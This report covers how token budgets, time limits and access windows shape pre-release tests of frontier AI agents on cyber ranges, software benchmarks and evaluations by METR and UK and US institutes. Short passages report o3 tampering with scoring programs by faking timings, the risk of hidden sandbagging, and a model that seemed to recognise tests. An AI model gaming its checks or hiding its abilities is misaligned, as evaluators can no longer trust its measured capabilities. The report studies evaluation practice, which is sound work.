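One of the institute's longest tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, gives a rough value for c. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a is 1, c is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would then allow tasks of up to about an hour and 40 minutes, and a cap of 50 million up to 33 hours. If a is 0.7, the limits are 34 minutes and 41 hours.

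Under the smaller cap, an agent gets a full attempt at a 20-minute task but runs out of tokens on a five-hour one, however capable it is. The formula also explains the logarithmic growth. If the tasks in a suite range from minutes to days, with about as many taking one to two hours as eight to sixteen, each doubling of the cap gives the agent enough tokens for about the same number of additional tasks.

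Individual tasks can fall far from the trend. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six tasks that take humans eight hours or more. By the estimate above, such tasks should need at least 12 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, solved all six in every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth in every attempt once the institute removed the cap. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that, in another test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and $1.73 to solve a challenge that had taken an expert about 12 hours.

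AISI also roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These estimates rise faster than its own exponent implies. A 40-hour task should need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so a few million would become one or two hundred million, not billions. An evaluator who plans a budget from these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

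### How the budget changes the time horizon

A token cap that cuts off the longest tasks also shortens the measured time horizon. When UK AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimated 80% horizon for the strongest models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget grew 20-fold, but the time horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. Under the power law, the horizon of a model limited only by tokens should have grown at least 20-fold. Most of these models' failures on very long tasks therefore probably have other causes as well, such as mistakes that more tokens do not fix.

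The token budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the year before July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a small one hides more of their ability.

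The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Human experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the institute relies on experts' estimates for the rest. In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap the newest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. The institute keeps the small cap for its trend partly for this reason and partly to keep results comparable over time, although it says the cap understates what the models can do. Estimates at 50 million tokens depend heavily on the statistical method used to compensate for the lack of harder tasks, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

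### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks test separate skills. To see whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network. There are no defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off an alarm, so success does not mean that an agent could break into a well-defended company. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens.

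UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The number of completed steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

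Results for later models and checkpoints come from several reports. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), together tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and CAISI (2026) published the findings. The result for Claude Opus 5 comes from *It was in the system card* (onyxdigital), which quotes the institute's findings from Anthropic's system card. The intervals in the table use the exact binomial method.

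| Model | Published | Attempts that finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

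The rise from 3 to 6 completions between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could be due to chance, since two equally good models with a true success rate near 50% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before. AISI points out that ability can jump without a new release, which matters to an evaluator who receives a late checkpoint and has no time to repeat the tests.

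By contrast, a larger budget did not obviously help GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

### What such an attempt costs

Soon after the first results, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost of one Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500 and of all ten at $125,000. Breunig calculated the cost per attempt by multiplying 100 million tokens by $125 per million. Crosley explains that $125 was the model's price for output, while input cost $25. An agent's tokens are nearly all input, and most of that input is history the server has already cached.

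UK AISI published its own figures three months later in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which Anthropic sold at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. That is 85 cents per million tokens, about a sixth of the price of fresh input, so the great majority of the tokens must have been cached. If cached input cost a tenth of the fresh price, a common discount, rereading it would account for up to $50 of the $85.

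The table uses the same assumptions for both models. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so the last row multiplies the $85 by five, as Crosley does to get "a few hundred dollars".

| How the 100 million tokens are priced | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| All as output | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| All as fresh input | $500 | $2,500 |
| At the rate UK AISI reported for Opus | $85 | About $425 |

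On this estimate, Breunig's figure was about 30 times too high, and the ten attempts cost about $4,000. The true cost could be somewhat higher if Mythos Preview wrote more text than Opus, or somewhat lower if the three attempts that finished stopped before using their full budget. Neither Opus model finished the range, and Crosley found no published price for an attempt that did.

Using cheaper models lowers the cost further, but they also made less progress. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran both models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

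### How long it takes

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, describes a newer and harder range, a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, so a corrected test could take longer.

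The test would take more than five hours even if the institute ran all 12 attempts in parallel. If the slowest attempt took a whole day, an evaluator could still run the test, find a setup error and run it again within a week. The 12 attempts would cost $600 if each cost as much as the fastest, which is low for a pre-release test. For a single range, an evaluator probably spends more time setting up the network and reading the transcripts than running the attempts.

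### Beyond cyber tasks

UK AISI's March results came only from cyber tasks. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether those results extend to other kinds of work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks, and added earlier data from the capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

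All six models used the same simple scaffold, with compaction at 130,000 tokens, and made ten attempts at each of the 398 tasks. That comes to 23,880 attempts, more than in the original Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In five of the attempts at each task, the scaffold reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and the agent could try again. In the other five, the agent could also submit new answers but got no feedback on whether they were correct.

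The table compares the largest budget other evaluators typically use with the larger budget in this study. The gains are averages across the six models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
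| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates, because their leaderboards limit time or turns, and McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens using their own attempts.

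The small software gains can be reconciled with AISI's July summary because the two comparisons start at different budgets. In the summary, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the upper end of what others already allow. Beyond that, further increases add little, and nearly doubling the SWE-Bench Pro budget raises the score by 0.3 points.

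Readers usually cannot tell which part of the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 sources reporting results on these benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

### Task type or model generation?

UK AISI's March experiment suggested that whether extra tokens help depends on the model's age, while the June study gives more weight to the task. To judge whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted it to a rate per tenfold increase, and called growth weak if that rate was below one percentage point.

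All six models stopped improving on the medical questions before 16,000 tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models in the data were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Model age doesn't explain either result, but results did vary with age in mathematics, where the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score, probably because it could not manage the next steps, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. In April, the older checkpoint's curve was still rising, and UK AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens.

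Newer models used large budgets mainly to solve harder tasks and to solve them more often. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. Later generations had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They solved those tasks more reliably on five benchmarks and with fewer tokens on four. But according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

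The type of task matters partly because some tasks give the agent feedback. An agent that attacks a test system or runs a program sees whether its idea worked and can try another, but it gets no such signal when it answers a medical question incorrectly. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the scaffold told the agent whether it was right, and nine points when it did not. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points against 13) and no clear difference on the other three benchmarks. A user with a real medical question can't tell the agent whether its answer is right, so a score obtained with feedback would overstate what the model could do for them.

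Task length may explain much of the remaining difference. METR found little gain beyond 5 million tokens in one software test, possibly because software tasks respond less to extra tokens than cyber tasks do. But UK AISI's power law covers METR's software tasks as well as its own cyber tasks, so long software tasks should also need large budgets. Scores on a suite of short tasks will stop rising early, whatever the subject, once the cap is large enough for every task the model can solve. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models on cyber and software tasks of equal length, with the same scaffold and feedback.

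The newest model is most likely to benefit from a larger token budget, but only if the tasks are long or let the agent check its own work. If last year's model stopped improving beyond a certain budget on the same tasks, that is weak evidence that the new model will stop improving at the same point.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can also split a fixed token budget across several attempts. Ten attempts with 1 million tokens each cost about as much as one attempt with 10 million, and take about a tenth of the time if run in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded.

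Splitting the token budget into several attempts helped most on questions that need no tools. The share solved rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median. Agents that had to work step by step on a computer gained less, from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts beat a single long one only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. With less, each short attempt ended before it made progress.

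The benefit of splitting also fell with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, though 12 problems are too few to be conclusive. If the pattern holds for longer tasks, short parallel attempts will understate the newest models' abilities most, and evaluators will have to wait for long attempts to finish.

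## A test attempt that ran for 19 days: the MirrorCode benchmark

In MirrorCode, a software benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR, a single attempt ran for 19 days. By comparison, the fastest successful attack on UK AISI's newest cyber range took a little over five hours. The MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600, which many evaluators could afford, but it would not have fitted into a two-week access window.

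### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In each task, an agent must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The agent can run the original with any input and see the output, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. It cannot read the source code or use the internet, so it has to design the whole program itself.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 programs, including Unix utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. Epoch AI sorts them into small, medium and large, and believes the most complex would take a human engineer months without AI. One of the programs, gotree, processes evolutionary trees and has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates the human effort for gotree at 2 to 17 weeks, based on judgment rather than timed human attempts.

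Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and a task counts as solved only if the output matches the original's exactly on every test. The agent can check its work against the visible tests while it develops, but Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox without the original program, so the agent's program cannot call it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

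### What the agents could rebuild

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the original results, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and they typically passed at least 90% of the tests on programs they failed to solve.

According to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and four more programs had an attempt that passed over 99% of the tests. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

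Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. At the $120 an hour that METR's human engineers cost, 2 to 17 weeks of work would cost $9,600 to $82,000. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they do not count as solved under the strict rule. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, while Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if the pkl version also failed only a few tests.

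Developers have released stronger models since those results came out in June 2026. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models on ProgramBench, a separate benchmark with the same kind of task. On 16 hard programs, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked for 67 minutes before stopping and passed 74% of the hidden tests, while a GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked for 32 minutes and passed 56%. GPT-6 Sol, the generation between them, stopped after 19 minutes and scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer agents do not always take longer.

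### A measure of software skill

MirrorCode measures general software ability and is not a safety test. Rebuilding gotree does not show that a model could attack a network or run an AI research project. Pre-release testers can still use the benchmark to learn how much very long attempts cost and how long they take.

The tasks are also easier than much real software work in one respect, because the agent has an exact specification and can compare its program with the original at any time. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of the programs are collections of standard functions that a model can write one by one. If so, success on a large program is weaker evidence that an agent can plan a complicated project than the line count suggests.

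Memorisation could also inflate the scores, because the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some with them, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out some contribution.

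### When time runs out before money

The 19-day attempt cost about $137 a day, or less than $6 an hour, while the gotree attempt cost about $18 an hour. A budget of $50,000 would pay for 19 attempts like the longest one, but none would finish in a two-week access window, even with a budget of $5 million.

For MLE-bench, unlike MirrorCode, money is a tighter limit than calendar time. With enough machines, an evaluator could finish any number of its 24-hour attempts in a day, but the GPU time for repeated passes is expensive. The same is true of other tests made up of many short attempts, but calendar time becomes the tighter limit once a single attempt approaches the length of the access window.

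### Could several agents share the work?

An attempt at a MirrorCode task takes so long because its steps depend on each other. The agent runs the original program, writes code, runs the tests, and looks at what failed before it decides what to change, so extra machines do not speed up the attempt.

An agent could, however, divide the program among subagents, which are further agents that it starts and directs. If a share f of the work can be divided among n agents, the attempt takes

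new time = old time × (1 − f + f / n)

If half of the work in the 19-day attempt could be divided among subagents, the attempt would still take at least 9.5 days, no matter how many were used. Finishing within a week would require dividing at least 63% of it. Gotree's 40 commands look like a natural way to split the work, and if the reader's comment is right, many of the other programs should be easy to split too.

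Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a main agent launch up to 20 subagents at once. On 30 randomly drawn ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took 40 minutes with subagents and 39 without. Subagents raised its cost per task from $5.69 to $18.32 and its score by about one percentage point. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 14% sooner with subagents, at 2.6 times the cost.

Subagents saved more time on NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build software libraries from written descriptions. They cut the average attempt from 27 to 19 minutes, at 3.8 times the cost. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so no test passes until the main agent has written the file that connects the modules. MirrorCode's tests also run the whole program.

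Results were more mixed for longer attempts. Lyu and colleagues kept agents working on three hard programs past the point where they would normally stop, for up to 20 hours with a single agent and usually up to four hours with subagents. On a program that displays differences between files, GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly higher with subagents than alone, in less than half the time. On a compiler, its final score was lower with subagents in all three runs. An extended run with subagents cost about $500 on average, compared with under $20 for a single agent that stopped on its own.

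An evaluator who is short of time but not of money might accept those odds. But allowing subagents changes the agent under test, and the evaluator would have to find out within the access window whether the new model uses subagents well.

Some of the time in a long attempt may also be wasted. In one extended run, GPT-6.1 Sol spent an hour checking only syntax highlighting, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. New sessions that started from the same code with an empty history passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that uses separate sessions for analysis, writing and review. The scaffold raised a small open model's score on ProgramBench from 35% to 56% of tests passed. Scaffolds like this could shorten attempts without parallel agents, although each session still has to wait for the one before it.

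### Fitting the test into an access window

For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens. It drops the small programs and tests agents on the other 15 in two programming languages each, usually Go and the less common Ada. Agents get three attempts at each of the resulting 30 tasks.

The 90 attempts can therefore take up to 90 × 7 = 630 agent-days. The test would take at most one week with all attempts running at once, three weeks with 30 agents in parallel, and nine weeks with ten. At the daily cost of the 19-day attempt, 630 agent-days would cost about $86,000. At the daily cost of the gotree attempt, they would cost about $271,000. The actual cost should be lower, since many attempts will finish early.

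The seven days will usually run out before the 10 billion tokens do. If an agent rereads a 100,000-token history at each turn and every reread token counts toward the limit, it would reach the limit after about 100,000 turns. To do that within a week, it would have to complete a turn about every six seconds.

A pre-release evaluator who adopted this protocol would also need time for setup and review. The table assumes three days for setup and four for review, and shows how many days would be left in access windows of one to four weeks if attempts used their full seven days.

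| Access window | 90 agents in parallel | 45 agents in parallel | 30 agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Two weeks | 0 days | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Three weeks | 7 days | 0 days | Does not fit |
| Four weeks | 14 days | 7 days | 0 days |

The spare days determine whether the evaluator can restart testing when a new checkpoint arrives. If one arrives five days after the attempts began, restarting sets testing back five days. With 90 agents, the evaluator could do this in a three-week window but not in a two-week one. Restarting would also waste up to 450 agent-days, worth about $62,000 at the daily cost of the 19-day attempt, and a larger budget would not recover the lost time.

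### What the seven-day limit gives up

The paper's protocol had no time limit, so an attempt could last 19 days. The leaderboard's time limit would have stopped that attempt after 37% of its running time. Only complete solutions count, so an unfinished program scores zero even if it passes most of the tests. Like a small token budget, the limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones MirrorCode was built to measure. Epoch AI did not report in its announcement whether the 19-day attempt succeeded, so it is unclear whether the limit would have turned a success into a failure.

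Epoch AI warns against comparing leaderboard scores directly with the paper's. Besides the time limit, the leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which makes it harder, and raises the token budget for medium programs from 1 billion to 10 billion.

A limit in days also makes the score depend on how fast the developer's servers run. An agent that needs 30 seconds per turn can complete about 20,000 turns in a week, but one that needs a minute can complete only about 10,000. Two equally able models could get different scores, and so could the same model before and after release. Limiting tokens or turns avoids this problem.

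Without a time limit, though, an evaluator cannot tell the developer when the results will be ready. If 89 attempts finish within a week and the last one takes 19 days, the evaluator has to wait for it or report without it.

### Would faster models remove the constraint?

Anthropic's fast mode offers a speed-up of at most 2.5 times. It would have cut the 19-day attempt to 7.6 days at best, which is still over the leaderboard's limit, and doubled the cost to about $5,200. If the agent spent half of its time waiting for compilers and tests, which fast mode does not speed up, the attempt would have taken 13.3 days.

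Much faster models would bring such an attempt well within a two-week window, provided that tools account for little of the run time. But as agents improve, evaluators need longer tasks to find their limits. UK AISI estimated that task lengths double every 4.7 months for cyber tasks. At that rate, a 2.5-fold speed-up would offset about six months of growth, if the time an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a human needs for the same task.

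## Outside tests done in days or a few weeks, 2024 to 2026

Most of the access windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed for agent tests since September 2024 lasted between three working days and three weeks. The 19-day MirrorCode attempt would have taken longer than nearly all of them allowed. Outside evaluators usually finished the attempts they had planned, but often could not say how capable the model was. The reasons included lack of time, low spending, information that the developer had not shared and, in a 2026 case, a model that seemed to recognise the tests.

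### METR and the o1 models

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before they answer, on 12 September 2024. METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September and tested both until 9 September, which gave it 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of access windows by the blogger miclchen, quotes these dates from METR's report. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the compilation and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries that quote a primary source are the most reliable.

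METR found that neither o1 model outperformed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) identifies that public model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a basic scaffold, the o1 models planned coherently and wrote good code in a single step, but they used tools poorly and responded badly to feedback. In a better scaffold, where they advised other agents, they matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

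A few days of work on the scaffold had produced most of that improvement, and METR could not tell how much a few more weeks would add. After the release, other developers' scaffolds raised o1-preview's coding performance substantially.

METR had the same difficulty with the full o1 model, which OpenAI released in December 2024. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's findings. With a scaffold tailored to it, o1 did about as well as humans given two hours per attempt. METR did not consider this a good upper bound, because the first changes to the scaffold had already improved performance significantly. It also estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were spurious, meaning they probably came from problems such as misused tools and were poor evidence of the model's ability.

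A METR staff member later cautioned that this definition is broad and includes many faults that are hard to fix. For earlier models, the staff member estimated that a small amount of work would fix about half of the faults it covers.

Even so, the effect on a measured time horizon could be large. Suppose an agent has a measured horizon of two hours, meaning it succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks. If 70% of its failures are spurious and half of those become successes after repairs, its success rate on these tasks rises to 67.5%. On the logistic curve used to estimate horizons, with β at 0.86, that corresponds to a horizon of about four hours and 40 minutes, more than double the measured two hours. The gain would be smaller if some of the repaired attempts failed for other reasons.

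More time would have helped METR find and fix these faults, but part of the problem was that OpenAI had not told METR which formats it had used to train the model to call tools. An evaluator needs days of trial and error to discover a format that the developer can supply in one message.

METR also tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi said that OpenAI had run some of its own tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the final model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its fuller report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release of o1.

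### The joint tests by the US and UK institutes

UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1 in late 2024. Both reports describe the access window only as a limited period. In each case, staff worked in the same order as METR, from practice tasks to the full tests and then the review.

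In the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that users would probably find techniques that the testers had missed. They expected that longer tests, more resources, more agent designs and observation of the model in real use would lead to firmer conclusions. UK AISI used a single agent design for its cyber tests and had not specialised it for particular tasks. During the tests, staff found that the agent's Python tool kept timing out and that it handled a network address badly. Fixing these faults raised the scores, which the institute took as a sign that further improvement was possible.

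The cyber scores are therefore a lower estimate of the model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 easiest tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and 36% of the 14 tasks at the next level. UK AISI staff also helped the model with three tasks by giving hints or editing its steps. On one of these, an attack on a network's address system, the model formed a correct plan but could not carry it out even with help. Failure with help is better evidence of a real limit than ten failed attempts without it, but helping takes staff time for every task.

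The institutes also spent much less on each model than a human would have cost for the same work. They warned that the models could show greater ability with more time, more attempts or agent designs that use resources better.

US AISI's results give some idea of the size of this compute shortfall. The institute ran 40 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. With a limit of 50 messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate would have been less than 1% lower. US AISI concluded that a limit above 100 might make only a modest difference. That is reasonable for a small increase, but the doubling from 50 to 100 messages is weak evidence about a 10- or 50-fold increase.

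The institutes found that o1 kept solving additional tasks as the number of messages grew, after the other models had mostly stopped improving. In later budget experiments, UK AISI found the same pattern in many newer models. A fixed limit of 100 messages probably lowered o1's score more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also reported that the early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Problems remained after the full tests, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then reran everything. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities given the time constraints and limitations of the exercise, and that more time for elicitation and manual probing would have yielded more insight.

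The scores were uneven, as one would expect from a model with faulty tool use. On US AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. On UK AISI's software tasks, it succeeded in 50% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 67%. The largest gap was in a test where the agent must notice that its tools return wrong answers, in which o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. With 10,000 attempts per model, chance cannot explain the difference. The institutes did not establish the cause, which could be the early version's faults or a real weakness.

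Reviewing transcripts would help separate these explanations, but UK AISI did not read every transcript for tasks that take a human up to four hours. It noted that some answers may have failed only because of their formatting.

### GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, on 27 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). METR had received an earlier checkpoint a week before. METR says a measurement typically takes at least seven days, so any fault could have delayed the results past the launch. In the same month, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and published its report on 4 April, after the model's release.

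METR had more time to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI reported in its system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. METR measured time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. It tested the models only in simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's* quotes METR as expecting higher scores with more elicitation effort.

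METR seemed less concerned about token budgets at that point. In a forum discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter noted that the two new models could use 16 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR staff member replied that the team had originally chosen 2 million as a limit high enough not to hold a model back. The staff member mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, but said the 2 million limit might be out of date. Later results on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks showed o3 still improving at 50 million tokens. METR's tasks were different, so this does not show that its limit was too low, but an evaluator running cyber tasks could not have relied on the same limit.

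METR also found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one task, which involved speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor, o3 tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR counted successful cheating as failure, but these attempts would have raised the score if nobody had noticed the cheating. Cutting review time to meet a deadline can therefore make a model look either more or less capable.

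This kind of cheating led METR to consider whether a model might also hide its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's output, but sandbagging might not be detectable from output alone, and reliable detection will probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. Another month of testing would not give an evaluator that access. OpenAI did share and explain some of its own test results, which was more help than METR had received on tool formats for o1.

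Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested the same models on cyber tasks. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025, five days before METR published its o3 results, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, according to a summary of the report in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

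GPT-4's testers, by contrast, had up to six months. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person with knowledge of the testing recalls that testers discovered some dangerous abilities two months in. Testers with only a week would have missed them unless they already knew what to look for.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, staff fine-tune a model on specialised data to bring out dangerous abilities. A former technical employee criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of the final version.

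OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The disclosed dates partly support the newspaper's account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. For GPT-4o, testers had access about two and a half months before the launch in May 2024. Four months later, METR had six days with o1-preview. However, the tests were of different kinds, because the earlier experts mostly probed the models by hand.

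METR's testing periods for OpenAI models lengthened after that, from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, about two to three weeks for o3, and three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025. The period then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR had o3 for longer than the "days" in the newspaper report, so OpenAI probably gave different testers different amounts of time.

OpenAI's argument about automation holds for the part of a test that runs on machines, which takes METR only about a day. But elicitation and review still need people, and METR found o1's spurious failures and o3's cheating through these steps. Automated tests also cover what their designers already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for the open-ended probing that found GPT-4's dangerous abilities late.

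Automation helps OpenAI's staff more than outside evaluators, because the staff know the model's tool formats and can start testing before training ends, while outside evaluators have to wait for the developer to grant access. The claim that checkpoints are nearly identical to final models does not fit o1 well, since an OpenAI employee had said the tested version followed instructions less well than the final one.

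### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

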